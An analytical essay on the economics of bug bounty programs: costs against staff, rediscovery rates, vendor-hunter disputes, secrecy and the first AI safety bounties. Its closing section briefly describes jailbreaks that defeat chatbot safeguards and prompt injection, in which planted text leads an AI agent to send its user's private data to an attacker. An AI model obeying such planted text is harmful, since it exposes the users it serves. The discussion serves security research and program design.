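The hourly team would also miss some hard flaws, so the first test would still understate how many there are. The second test is the cheapest to run, and a platform could run it across dozens of programs by randomly choosing which ones raise the price.

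### Has AI moved hunters to deeper flaws?

In HackerOne's 2026 survey of 408 active hunters, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% named business logic as their fastest-growing category. Based on surveys and interviews with more than 2,000 people, Bugcrowd (2026) similarly concludes that hackers now automate the search for easy flaws and spend their own time on complex ones.

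This is weak evidence. People may describe the work they would like to be doing, and someone who attempts more difficult targets doesn't necessarily find anything. The HackerOne statement also combines complexity with higher pay, so a hunter could agree with it because of either one. Sprague herself calls the evidence for a human advantage in business logic "suggestive rather than conclusive".

Counts of actual reports only modestly support the claim. In the year to June 2025, valid business logic reports grew by 19%, which raised their share from about 2.1% to 2.4%. Reports of misconfigurations, which are among the shallowest flaws on the list, grew faster, by 29%. That year ended well before the AI surge of February 2026, so the pattern may have changed since.

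For 2026 there are figures on severity. In its April announcement, HackerOne said that high and critical flaws had risen to 32% of the total, from a historical 26 to 28%. But vendors have been paying less, or nothing, for minor flaws, and this could produce the same rise. Suppose a program used to accept 100 reports, of which 27 were high or critical. If it stops accepting 16 of the minor ones, the severe share becomes:

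27 ÷ 84 ≈ 32%

Hunters would have found exactly the same flaws as before.

Standoff Bug Bounty, a Russian platform, accepted 3,200 reports in the first nine months of 2025 and 4,700 in the same months of 2026, according to Коммерсантъ's *Баги от ума*. High and critical flaws rose from 792 to 1,334, or from 25% to 28% of accepted reports. The number of less severe flaws rose too, by about 40%, so the platform did not get its higher share of severe flaws just by rejecting minor reports. Some of the increase in severe flaws may have come from new customers with weaker systems.

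Severity is only one measure of depth, and AI may be making severe flaws easier to find. According to HackerOne's 2026 report, reports of flaws in source code tripled in a year. Lee writes that several hunters often run AI code scanners on the same open-source repositories, which produces more duplicate reports. A flaw that several people find with similar tools is shallow by the scanner measure, even if it is severe.

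Tools from a year earlier were much more limited. HackerOne received just over 1,100 reports from hackbots in the period its 2025 report covers, and Williams writes that 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting. By 2026, AI tools had helped find Bynario's Screen Sharing flaw and, by Google's account, had made finding some Chrome flaws routine. The same flaw could therefore count as deep in 2024 and shallow in 2026. To compare the two years fairly, a platform would have to run the same scanner on the vulnerable software from both years and count how many of the reported flaws it finds.

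## Do bounties make software safer, and at what cost?

Over three years in the early 2010s, Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for flaws in Chrome, an average of about $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for flaws in Firefox, an average of about $3,000. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found that the programs supplied 28% of the patched flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. They judged both programs cost-effective compared with hiring full-time security researchers.

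SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* gives the figures behind that judgement. The programs cost an average of $485 a day at Chrome and $658 a day at Firefox. The study estimated that a developer on a browser's security team costs around $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% in overheads. But $150,000 a year is only $411 per calendar day. If the programs' costs are also per calendar day, Chrome's rewards cost as much as 1.2 developers and Firefox's as much as 1.6.

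Google paid about $400,000 in 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, or about $1,080 per bounty. Its most prolific in-house researcher found 263 flaws. If that person cost $150,000 a year and both counts cover the same three years, each of those flaws cost about $1,710, roughly 60% more. But SecurityWeek wrote that bounties could be from two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts, and SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013) put the advantage at up to 100 times. Chrome's bounties would be 100 times cheaper only if the employee found about four flaws in those three years. An employee who found so few would probably be spending most of their time on other work that bounties don't pay for, such as reviewing designs or fixing bugs.

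Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, repeated the comparison with data collected from HackerOne in December 2018 and January 2019. The average program paid $230 a day, or $83,950 a year, and received 156 valid reports a year, or about $538 per report. They estimated the first-year cost of a software engineer at $65,133, based on the average London salary plus recruitment costs, and concluded that a program costs less than two engineers.

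An engineer on that salary would have to find 121 flaws a year to match $538 per flaw. Walshe and Simpson concede that the comparison is of limited use because they don't know how many flaws an engineer finds. Their salary figure also leaves out the overheads that Finifter and colleagues included, which makes the engineer look cheaper.

A few large programs also raise the average, so it doesn't describe a typical program. PayPal was spending $3,766 a day, the delivery company Postmates $3,732 in its first week, and the media company Oath $2,730. If the average covers all 212 HackerOne programs in the data, these three account for about a fifth of total spending.

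Walshe and Simpson also say that a vendor can expect 13 critical flaws a year. At their average price of $7,924, those flaws alone would cost about $103,000, which is more than the whole program costs. They took the share of critical flaws from the 3,000 most recent disclosed reports, and that share is probably higher than in all the reports vendors receive. The average program is therefore likely to get fewer than 13.

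### Adding the staff time

Both studies compare only the rewards with salaries, leaving out the work of sorting reports and repairing flaws. The table adds this work to the average program in Walshe and Simpson's study. It assumes that a quarter of reports are valid, as at GitLab in 2023, that each report takes three hours to sort and each flaw ten hours to repair, and that an engineer works 1,800 hours a year. The platform fee is the 5% that HackerOne added to bounties for programs on its free plan.

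| Item | Amount per year | Equivalent number of engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | $83,950 | 1.29 |
| Platform's charge | $4,198 | 0.06 |
| Sorting 624 reports | 1,872 hours | 1.04 |
| Repairing 156 flaws | 1,560 hours | 0.87 |
| Total | | 3.26 |

With sorting and repair included, each repaired flaw costs about $1,360, two and a half times the cost of rewards alone. The vendor has to repair a flaw whoever finds it, so the cost of repair doesn't affect the choice between hunters and staff. The cost of sorting reports does, because staff engineers don't submit hundreds of worthless ones. Without repair, the program costs as much as 2.39 engineers, who would each have to find only 65 flaws a year to match it.

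That number depends heavily on the validity rate. If 5% of reports are valid, sorting alone takes more than five engineers, and an employee who finds 24 flaws a year does as well as the bounty. A vendor that already gets many bad reports may therefore do better to hire someone, if it can find a person who is good at this work. A bounty can also help with recruitment. According to SecurityWeek, Google and Mozilla each hired at least three people who had done unusually well in their programs.

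### What would staff have missed?

A vendor gains little by paying for a flaw that its own engineers would have found a week later. Chrome's 28% share doesn't show how often this happened, because once the vendor fixes a flaw, nobody can tell how long its staff would have taken to find it.

Google's own study doesn't settle whether bounties find flaws that staff would have missed. Wang and colleagues say that "high-value" could mean flaws that internal engineers would struggle to find, but they measure value by tier, severity and merit. A high-merit report is often novel, which suggests that staff might have missed the flaw. But merit also depends on how clearly the report explains the flaw, and staff may have been about to find a well-explained flaw themselves.

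*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 study of Chromium and Firefox, compares flaws found by outside hunters, internal teams and attackers. The three groups tended to find different types of flaws, which is the best evidence that hunters complement a vendor's staff. The study also suggests that vendors should steer hunters towards the types that attackers exploit. Otherwise, a bounty could uncover many flaws but miss the ones that matter most to attackers.

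A difference in the types of flaws that hunters and staff find doesn't prove that staff would have missed the ones hunters found. Hunters look for flaws that earn rewards, while engineers work on what their managers assign, so engineers with different assignments might have found the same flaws. The comparison with attackers is also weak because it can include only attacks that somebody noticed.

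A vendor could test directly whether its own engineers would have found the flaws that hunters reported. It could give last year's version of the product to engineers who had not worked on the repairs, withhold the hunters' reports, and count how many of those flaws the engineers find in a fixed number of hours. Chrome's 48-hour window and Firefox's seven-day window for internal tools already provide some evidence, because they show which outside reports the vendor's tools would soon have matched. But a low match rate for the tools would not show what staff might find in six months.

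### Would an attacker have found it?

Even a flaw that staff would have missed may be harmless if nobody else ever finds it. Roughly, the benefit of a report is:

expected saving = *a* × *r* × *L*

Here *a* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw before the vendor fixed it, *r* is the chance that the fix reaches users in time, and *L* is the loss from an attack. If *a* is 6%, *r* is 80% and *L* is $100,000, the report saves $4,800 on average. If *a* is only 1%, it saves $800, less than the $1,360 the vendor spent on the report.

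Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that the benefit was large enough. If a product has thousands of flaws, an attacker is unlikely to pick the one a hunter has just reported, and fixing it leaves plenty of others. Publishing the fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Rescorla looked in public vulnerability records for signs that products were running out of flaws, but he couldn't rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate for years.

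Similarly, Walshe and Simpson found that most bounty programs received reports at a fairly steady rate after a burst at launch. They count this in the programs' favour because it makes costs predictable, but one would also expect a steady rate if repairs barely reduced the supply of flaws. There are other possible explanations, though. Vendors keep introducing flaws as they write new code, and HackerOne had more hunters every year, which could have kept reports steady even as flaws became scarcer.

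Rescorla's argument is weaker if different people tend to find the same flaws. Three studies have estimated how often this happens. Andy Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, searched Microsoft's security bulletins for flaws credited to more than one independent finder. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicates in the records of several software projects. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, followed a private stockpile of attack tools to see when outsiders discovered the flaws those tools relied on.

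| Study | Flaws | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins | About 8% |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 4,300, in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL | 15 to 20% within a year |
| Ablon and Bogart | About 200 in a private stockpile | 5.7% within a year |

The studies' findings differ partly because they sampled different flaws. People build stockpiles from flaws they expect to stay secret, so stockpiles contain fewer easily found flaws. Project records include new flaws in recent code, which many hunters search at once with similar tools.

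Each method also misses some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could see when a flaw in the stockpile had become public, but not whether a foreign intelligence service had secretly found it. In a project's records, rediscovery mostly stops when the vendor ships a fix, so the count is too low for flaws that would otherwise have stayed open for years. All three studies count only discoveries by people who came forward or became known, which leaves out attackers who keep a flaw secret, so these rates are only a rough guide to *a*.

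If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% a year, a flaw that would otherwise have stayed open for three years has about a 16% chance of being rediscovered in that time. That risk could justify what a bounty program spends on a severe flaw, but probably not what it spends on a minor one that attackers wouldn't bother to use.

AI tools have probably made it more common for different people to find the same flaw, if it is one the tools can detect, since Linux kernel maintainers now see several people report the same bug on the same day. A report of such a flaw is worth more than it would have been in 2017, because attackers can run the same tools, but the vendor also has less time to act on it.

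### Do vendors with bounties suffer fewer breaches?

There is very little evidence on whether bounties make software safer, and none of it is causal. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* compares the number of major breaches in 2019 with the number during the Covid-19 outbreak. It fell from nine to eight at firms with bounty programs and rose from 71 to 97 at other firms.

The difference between −11% and +37% is based on very few incidents. If breaches at firms with bounties had also risen by 37%, there would have been about 12. With an average of 12.3, chance alone would produce eight or fewer in about one year in seven. Firms that run bounties also tend to be large technology companies, which may have coped better with remote work for reasons unrelated to hunters. The paper doesn't adjust for this, and it uses the comparison as background rather than as a test.

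A proper test would be difficult because breaches are rare. Suppose 2% of firms suffer a major breach each year and a bounty cuts this to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 11,000 firm-years of data with bounties, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. HackerOne has roughly 1,950 active programs, so its customers would take more than five years to supply the data with bounties. The rest would have to come from similar firms without programs, but a firm that has just had a security scare may be more likely both to start a program and to suffer a breach.

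Bounty platforms could help by matching each program's opening date with public breach notices. Firms that joined later could then serve as a comparison for those that joined earlier. This would not be a randomised experiment, but it would be far better than comparing vendors that chose to run bounties with vendors that didn't.

### Bounties as a race

Economists have studied bounties with models of how hunters, attackers and vendors respond to one another, rather than with breach data. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), the vendor decides when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Hunters and attackers then choose how hard to search, and only the first to find a flaw gains from it.

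Let there be *n* expert hunters and *m* attackers, and let *K* be the chance that a severe flaw remains at release. *H* is what a hunter gains from finding it, in money and reputation, divided by a measure of the cost of searching. *A* is the attacker's gain divided by the attacker's cost. Each hunter's chance of being first is:

(1 ÷ (*n* + *m*)) × [1 + *m* × *K* × (*H* − *A*) ÷ ((*n* + *m* − 1) × (*n* + *m*))]

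Suppose there are five hunters and five attackers, with *K* at 0.5 and *A* at 6. If reputation alone gives hunters an *H* of 2, one of the hunters wins 44% of the time. If the vendor adds a reward that raises *H* to 10, that rises to 56%. The reward makes hunters search harder, so attackers more often reach the bug too late, even though there are as many attackers as before.

Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a bounty raises the vendor's expected profit, as long as the best reward is above zero and neither hunters nor attackers are certain to find a flaw first. But the two sides' chances in their formula always add up to 100%, so somebody finds every severe flaw, and attackers find any that hunters don't. This assumes away Rescorla's objection. If nobody would have found many of the flaws without a bounty, the same reward buys less protection.

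In the model, a vendor with a bounty also ships earlier, which could worry its customers. The bounty makes leftover flaws less costly to the vendor, so another month of testing before release is worth less. Gal-Or and colleagues say this applies in practice only if the vendor can sort reports and ship safe repairs quickly, and they recommend using bounties in addition to internal testing, not instead of it. A manager under pressure to launch might ship early without meeting those conditions.

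They also consider how AI might change the race. If it makes searching easier for both sides equally, both find flaws faster but the logic stays the same. If it helps attackers more, *A* rises relative to *H*, and the vendor has to offer more for severe flaws.

The original model leaves out the vendor's cost of reading reports. Oyama and colleagues add that cost and find that, at the parameter values they use, a platform's anti-spam rules never benefit a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty, because it can already reduce the number of hunters by paying less. The rules can help only a vendor that set its bounty without considering the cost of reading reports and then never changed it.

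### When hackers can be rivals or partners

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* instead assumes that the same person might attack a vendor or help it, depending on which pays better. In this model, a reward persuades some would-be attackers to sell the flaws they find to the vendor, and it brings in people who would never have attacked but now find it worthwhile to search. Other attackers would make so much from an attack that no sensible reward could tempt them.

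The vendor benefits if hackers are much better than its own staff at finding flaws, or if enough would-be attackers can be bought off. The paper uses this to explain why Google and Meta run bounties while the business software company Oracle has criticised them. Many casual hackers probe Google's and Meta's public websites anyway, and some will accept a modest reward. Oracle's products need specialist knowledge, so the few people able to attack them may expect to earn more from an attack than from a bounty.

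It also offers a reason why hunters feel underpaid. The vendor has to offer the same reward to everyone, including harmless people who would otherwise not have searched. Paying them adds to the vendor's costs, so it may set the reward too low to win over some attackers it could have afforded to pay. A higher reward would be better for society, but the vendor doesn't count the hunters' gains as a benefit.

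A bounty also leads the vendor to search less itself. Hunters make it harder for the vendor's staff to find flaws first, and when a hunter finds one, the vendor pays only a reward instead of suffering a breach. Committed attackers may try harder in response to the weaker internal effort, but in the model, security still improves.

An example with invented effort levels shows how this can happen. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw first is the attackers' effort divided by everyone's total effort plus an allowance for the chance that nobody finds it.

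| | Without a bounty | With a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own effort | 4 | 3 |
| Would-be attackers whom a reward can persuade | 2, attacking | 2, reporting |
| Committed attackers | 2 | 2.5 |
| New hunters | 0 | 2 |
| Allowance for nobody finding the flaw | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of an attack | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 2.5 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 22% |

The risk of an attack falls by almost half, even though the vendor cuts its effort by a quarter and the committed attackers work harder.

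This also assumes that the vendor repairs a flaw at once and at no cost. In the example, hunters report the flaw 35% of the time. If the vendor failed to repair it in half of those cases and attackers then found it, the chance of an attack would rise back to 39%, erasing nearly all of the gain. A vendor that responded to a bounty by cutting its security team could cause such failures, since the people who search for flaws are often the ones who understand the reports and the repairs.

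### Repair as the limit in 2026

Many vendors now receive more valid reports than they can handle, as programs on HackerOne and curl's maintainers have found. If a team can repair 20 flaws a month and the number reported rises from 18 to 30, after a year it has 120 unrepaired flaws, and a new one joins a six-month queue. Paying hunters more doesn't increase the number of flaws the team can repair, so another report helps only if it reveals a flaw more serious than one the team was about to fix, and the team fixes the more serious one first.

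Money would then do more good if spent on repairs rather than rewards. On the assumptions used for Walshe and Simpson's average program, a repair takes ten hours of an engineer's time and costs about $360, so $1,000 pays for nearly three repairs. In rewards, $1,000 buys fewer than two valid reports, which the vendor still has to sort and find time to fix. A company can hire engineers to make repairs, but a volunteer project often can't, because only a few people know the code well enough to change it safely.

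The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source software, paid people for finding flaws in projects that its sponsors did not run. Each valid report created work for maintainers, who might have no paid time to do it. AI tools then made flaws easier to find without giving maintainers more hours, and HackerOne paused the fund's payouts in 2026. The pause was a reasonable response to that imbalance, although hunters who had relied on the fund lost income, and attackers with the same tools had no reason to stop looking for flaws.

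Paying for repairs as well as reports could help. Google already pays hunters extra for patches it uses in Chrome, and AI tools can draft patches quickly. But as Gal-Or and colleagues point out, automation can shorten the work of drafting patches while adding to the work of checking them. A stranger's patch may fix the symptom and leave the flaw, or it may introduce a new flaw, as the change recommended in one AI report to curl would have done.

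Record numbers of patches are therefore an ambiguous sign of safety. Vendors are removing flaws, which makes users safer if attackers would soon have found the same ones. But every published fix also shows attackers where older versions are weak, and it protects only users who install it. When a vendor publishes 22 fixes at once, as curl did in October, a user who puts off the update for a month is exposed to all the flaws they fix during that time.

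## Who judges the reports, and do hunters trust the verdict?

A vendor with more flaws than it can repair has a reason to play down the next one. In most programs, the company that pays the reward also decides whether the report is valid, how severe the flaw is and what it earns, so it has a financial reason too. On GitHub's public price list, grading a flaw as medium instead of high saves the company $3,000. By the time the company grades the flaw, the hunter has handed over the details and can't take them back if the reward is disappointing.

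Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, examined the January 2016 rules of 111 public programs on HackerOne. Vendors often reserved the final decision on whether to pay, and some reserved the right to change the rules at any time. If a program's rules conflicted with HackerOne's guidelines, the program's rules took precedence.

A vendor that underpays hunters may lose their future reports. It therefore does better to grade honestly when:

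*s* < *q* × *L*

Honesty pays for the vendor when *qL* is greater than *s*, where *s* is what the vendor saves with an unfair verdict, *q* is the chance that other hunters hear about it, and *L* is the value of the reports they would then withhold. If *s* is $3,000 and *L* is $20,000, *q* must be above 15%. Rules that stop hunters from publishing their reports lower *q*. But the engineer who grades a flaw doesn't keep the money saved, and many low grades are probably honest disagreements or mistakes.

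### What hunters value

The most detailed evidence on hunters' views comes from Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*. They first asked 56 hunters to list, in their own words, what influenced their choice of program, why they left programs, what they liked and disliked about the work, and which platform features they found useful. They sorted the answers into 78 factors, then merged the reasons for leaving with the other challenges because the two lists overlapped, which left 54 factors in four groups.

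Next, 159 hunters rated all 54 factors on a seven-point scale. Averaging the ratings would have assumed that the step from "moderately" to "very" important is the same size as the step from "very" to "extremely". Akgul and colleagues avoided this by looking only at which of two factors each hunter rated higher. From these comparisons they estimated a worth, π, for every factor. The chance that a hunter prefers factor *j* to factor *k* is:

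π*ⱼ* ÷ (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*)

The table shows the factors at the top and bottom of each group. Worths are comparable only within a row. Among the benefits, money has a worth of 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so under the model, money has an 80% chance of beating reputation.

| Group | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of bug hunting | Money (0.191), learning (0.170), enjoyment (0.140) | Reputation (0.048), non-cash rewards (0.013) |
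| Choice of program | Scope (0.156), expected reward (0.120), reward table (0.117) | Vendor's industry (0.021), vendor's country (0.006) |
| Challenges | Slow or missing replies (0.130), dissatisfaction with the response (0.120), unclear scope (0.082) | Legal threats (0.028), language problems (0.014) |
| Platform features | Easy payment (0.156), easy reporting (0.142), access to published reports (0.137) | Reputation system (0.043), triage by the platform (0.023) |

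Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters about the reasons behind such ratings. Learning matters to hunters partly because it leads to future rewards. They said they had to keep up with new technology to continue finding flaws, and 18 said they studied published reports. Some then tried the attacks they had read about against other companies.

Scope ranks first in the second group because hunters use it to predict how much they will find. Fifteen interviewees preferred a broad scope, mostly because it gave them more places to look. A narrow scope crowds hunters into fewer places and makes a real flaw more likely to fall outside the rules. Scope's lead is modest, with only a 57% chance in the model of ranking above expected reward.

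Most of the 159 probably answered a message that Akgul and colleagues sent to 586 hunters who had a public report from the first half of 2020. The ratings therefore mostly reflect the views of hunters who had succeeded at least once, before the recent flood of AI-written reports.

### Complaints on both sides

Slow replies and unsatisfactory ones are almost tied as the worst problem. Interviewees used "slow" to describe different delays, including late first replies, severity decisions and payments. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a vendor's evaluation, usually over whether a flaw was valid, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate, or whether they could publish it.

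Eight interviewees blamed vendors' staff for misunderstanding reports, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One described vendors that asked for more information, fixed the flaw, lowered its severity and then stopped replying. A hunter can't easily tell whether such a vendor is cheating or has honestly changed its mind. Hunters face the same doubt when a vendor labels a report a duplicate, unless the vendor shows them the earlier report. Four interviewees said being added to that report reassured them, even without a reward.

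Some of these disputes could reduce security. Two hunters said they might not report a possible flaw, to avoid an argument about scope, and another said frustration made exploiting flaws more tempting. But Akgul and colleagues did not follow hunters over time, so they can't say how many leave a program because of a bad verdict. The interview counts also don't measure how common these views are among all hunters, because the interviewers concentrated on the subjects each person cared about most.

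Vendors have complaints too. When pay depends on severity, the extra $3,000 for a higher grade gives hunters as much reason to argue for that grade as it gives vendors to refuse it. A hunter can ask for a second look in a few minutes, but an engineer may then have to reproduce the attack again. Nine interviewees partly blamed hunters for poor communication, mainly because of unclear reports, and one admitted to sometimes submitting without reading the whole scope. The maintainers of curl accused some reporters of bad faith. Neither Akgul and colleagues nor Laszka and colleagues measured how often hunters exaggerate severity, so it is unclear which side causes more of the disputes.

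### What a platform's mediator can change

A hunter who disagrees with a verdict can ask the platform to mediate. The mediator can get the vendor to reply, explain the attack to a manager without technical training, or persuade the hunter that the vendor is right. But Akgul and colleagues point out that platforms generally can't override the vendor's final assessment. Mediation can therefore resolve a misunderstanding, but it can't force payment from a vendor that understands the report and still refuses.

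Five interviewees described mediation positively and eight negatively. Some got no response to their requests, and one said replies came every two weeks with no sign of progress. Four thought platforms favoured the companies that pay them. That suspicion is reasonable, because a platform loses more when one of its largest customers leaves than when one ordinary hunter does. But it needs hunters as a group, so it would suffer if it became known for ignoring them.

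Hunters ranked mediation ninth of 13 platform features and triage by the platform last. But five interviewees preferred the platform's analysts to the vendor's own staff, because the analysts had more experience dealing with hunters.

### Legal protection

Testing a company's systems without permission can expose a hunter to a lawsuit or prosecution. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against hunters who follow its rules. Sixteen interviewees called programs without a safe harbour risky, and six said they would not consider them. In the ratings, safe harbour ranked fourth among 10 benefits and fifth among 15 factors in choosing a program, even though legal threats ranked near the bottom of the challenges. These results are compatible because a hunter who works only where the vendor offers protection has less to fear.

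Amit Elazari, a co-author of the survey, called bounty rules a form of "private ordering" in the title of a 2019 book chapter, meaning that companies' contracts set rules that could otherwise come from legislation. Hunters therefore depend on each vendor's wording. One interviewee described testing a permitted website and finding that the test also reached systems the vendor had excluded, where a safe harbour might not apply.

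Akgul and colleagues support a general safe harbour for all good-faith security research, including research on companies that haven't promised one themselves. They say a 2022 US Department of Justice policy on when to charge people under the main federal computer-crime law is a step in that direction.

Vendors may have a reason not to offer a safe harbour. In the model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, offering one can lower the vendor's payoff. One possible reason is that legal risk discourages people who would attack as well as those who would report, and a safe harbour makes it safer for both to start searching. Neither the study of hunters nor the study of rules measured what happened after a vendor added one.

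### Secrecy

A non-disclosure term forbids a hunter from publishing a report, either for a set time or permanently. Before bounties became common, security specialists argued for years about when to publish flaws and settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing it. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a 2025 conference talk, the lawyer Kendra Albert argues that confidentiality agreements on bounty platforms undermine this compromise because they can prevent hunters from ever publishing. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier thinks that coordinated disclosure is a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat."

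In 2016, HackerOne's guidelines let hunters publish a report 180 days after submitting it, although a program could set its own terms. According to platform rules quoted in binreaper's blog post *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), hunters still can't publish a report marked "informative" or "not applicable" without checking with the program. Hunters who accept an invitation to a private program agree never to disclose what they submit there. They get a final warning for their first unauthorised disclosure and a permanent ban for their second.

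Under these rules, a vendor that rejects a report can also stop the hunter from contesting the rejection in public. This is hard to justify when the vendor says the report describes no security problem, but easier when the report is marked "informative", since it may describe a real risk that attackers could exploit.

Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and chief technology officer, defended private programs in an interview with CSO. He said some customers have legal, regulatory and risk-management concerns, and that a private program lets them build a relationship with a few hunters first. But those concerns are a better argument for temporary secrecy than for permanent secrecy.

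Secrecy also harms users. Gal-Or and colleagues explain that a vendor saves money by delaying a patch, and can delay more easily when nobody else knows about the flaw. They cite earlier research in which vendors patched faster when flaws were public. Telang and Hydari (2025), in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs*, argue for mandatory disclosure standards and stronger government oversight, partly because users can't judge a product's quality if they never hear about its flaws. The research on patching supports their concern, but it doesn't show how a disclosure mandate would affect bounty programs, and some vendors might close theirs in response.

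In *Bounty Everything* (2022), Ellis and Stevens connect secrecy and vendor control to hunters' working conditions. Their report draws on more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, the Columbia University institute that hosted its launch. They argue that badly designed programs use insecure labor to support a business model of releasing unfinished software and fixing it later. The interviews are good evidence of that insecurity, but they can't show whether software companies would release better products without bounties.

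Hunters' preferences give vendors little reason to be more open about reports. When choosing where to work, hunters ranked a program's willingness to allow publication 12th of 15 factors, yet they ranked access to published reports third among platform features. Hunters benefit from the reports other programs publish, so a vendor that keeps its own secret loses few hunters. A platform-wide publication rule would address this better than asking vendors to volunteer.

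### Do clearer rules help?

Laszka and colleagues compared program rules with the number of flaws each vendor had resolved, using 54 programs with enough data. They adjusted for factors including the program's age, its average bounty and the popularity of the vendor's website. Programs with a clause on public disclosure had resolved about 60 more flaws than those without one, and programs with a clause on duplicates about 47 more. The estimate for a clause on legal action was 23 more, but its standard error was 27, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

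These differences don't show that adding a clause attracts hunters, because a vendor that writes careful rules may also reply faster or have more systems to test. The disclosure result isn't evidence for openness either, because the clause may restrict publication. Programs with longer rules also had more resolved flaws, but that relationship nearly disappeared once the analysis included the individual clauses.

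The table separates this evidence from proposals that still need testing.

| Remedy | What it could fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules and reward tables | Disputes about what counts and what it earns | Some clauses go with more resolved flaws, but the cause is unclear |
| Deadlines or regular updates | Long silences | Hunters rate silence as the worst problem, but the studies did not test deadlines |
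| Adding hunters to the original report | Doubts about duplicate labels | Four interviewees found it reassuring |
| Published mediation results | Suspicion that platforms favour vendors | Proposed by Akgul and colleagues |
| Insurance for hunters when a vendor rejects mediation | Unpaid valid reports | Proposed by Akgul and colleagues |
| Final decisions by someone other than the vendor | The vendor's conflict of interest | Audit contests use them, but their existence doesn't prove they are fairer |

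When a vendor publishes a price list, it still decides how severe each bug is, so the list limits disputes about price more than disputes about severity. Deadlines for verdicts can also backfire, because an overloaded engineer can meet them by rejecting reports. A vendor that sets deadlines would therefore need to let hunters appeal quick rejections.

### Judges who don't work for the target

In Code4rena's smart-contract audit contests, the project could comment on a finding about its code, but a separate judge decided whether the finding was valid and how severe it was. The fixed prize pool also changed what each side stood to gain from the decision.

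Suppose the findings in a $50,000 pool have earned 100 shares. A hunter who is the only one to find a medium-risk flaw has 3 shares, worth $1,500. If the judge raises the flaw to high risk, the hunter has 10 of 107 shares, worth about $4,670. The other hunters lose about $3,170 between them, while the project still pays $50,000. The project therefore saves nothing by arguing for a lower grade, and the other hunters have a reason to challenge an exaggerated one.

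The project may still want findings graded as less severe to protect its reputation, and it would again have a financial motive if it had promised a larger prize pool for more severe findings. The judge is not fully independent either, because the platform that runs the contest wants the project's business. A platform could reduce that problem by choosing judges at random and publishing how often they side with each party.

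An ordinary bounty program could borrow the outside judge without the fixed pool by allowing appeals. Free appeals would invite hunters to dispute every medium grade. If the hunter had to pay a $300 deposit, refundable on success, an appeal worth $3,000 would pay off only when:

*p* × $3,000 > (1 − *p*) × $300

Here *p* is the chance of winning the appeal, which would have to be above about 9%. Charging the vendor for each appeal it loses would likewise give it a reason to grade carefully the first time.

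The judge would also need access to enough evidence to decide. In a smart-contract contest, everyone can read the code and rerun the attack. But a flaw in a company's private systems may depend on internal settings or customer data that the vendor won't show an outsider, and the judge would then have to rely on the vendor's account of the damage.

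## What have bounties on AI systems' safety produced so far?

AI developers have paid outsiders to look for three kinds of problem. The first is an ordinary security flaw, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's chats. The second is a safeguard failure, such as when somebody gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon although its developer trained it to refuse. The third is harm that a system does when nobody is attacking it, such as treating people differently according to their skin colour.

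Developers offer the most for security flaws. OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $172,000 with bonuses for an exceptional one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI was offering $50,000 to anyone who could defeat its biology safeguards. Bounties for biased behaviour have been rare and much smaller.

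Three of the five programs in the table exclude jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past an AI system's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks through separate programs with restricted entry.

| Program | Pays for | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | Security and abuse flaws | Excluded |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Excluded |
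| OpenAI, biology | Jailbreaks that work on a whole set of biology questions | The only target |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded |
| Anthropic, model safety | Jailbreaks that work across many biology questions | The only target |

Google's AI bug bounty program offers up to $20,000 but excludes "alignment issues", in which models behave in ways their developers did not intend, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants to hear about these problems but doesn't think a reward program is the right way to handle them. It had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. Under Google's (2023) criteria for an earlier version of the program, a harmful answer didn't count if the same information was already online.

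OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety program in March. One target is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an AI agent reads and follows, perhaps by sending the attacker its user's private data. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some serious flaws. An attack that works 30% of the time and reaches 1,000 users would hijack about 300 agents.

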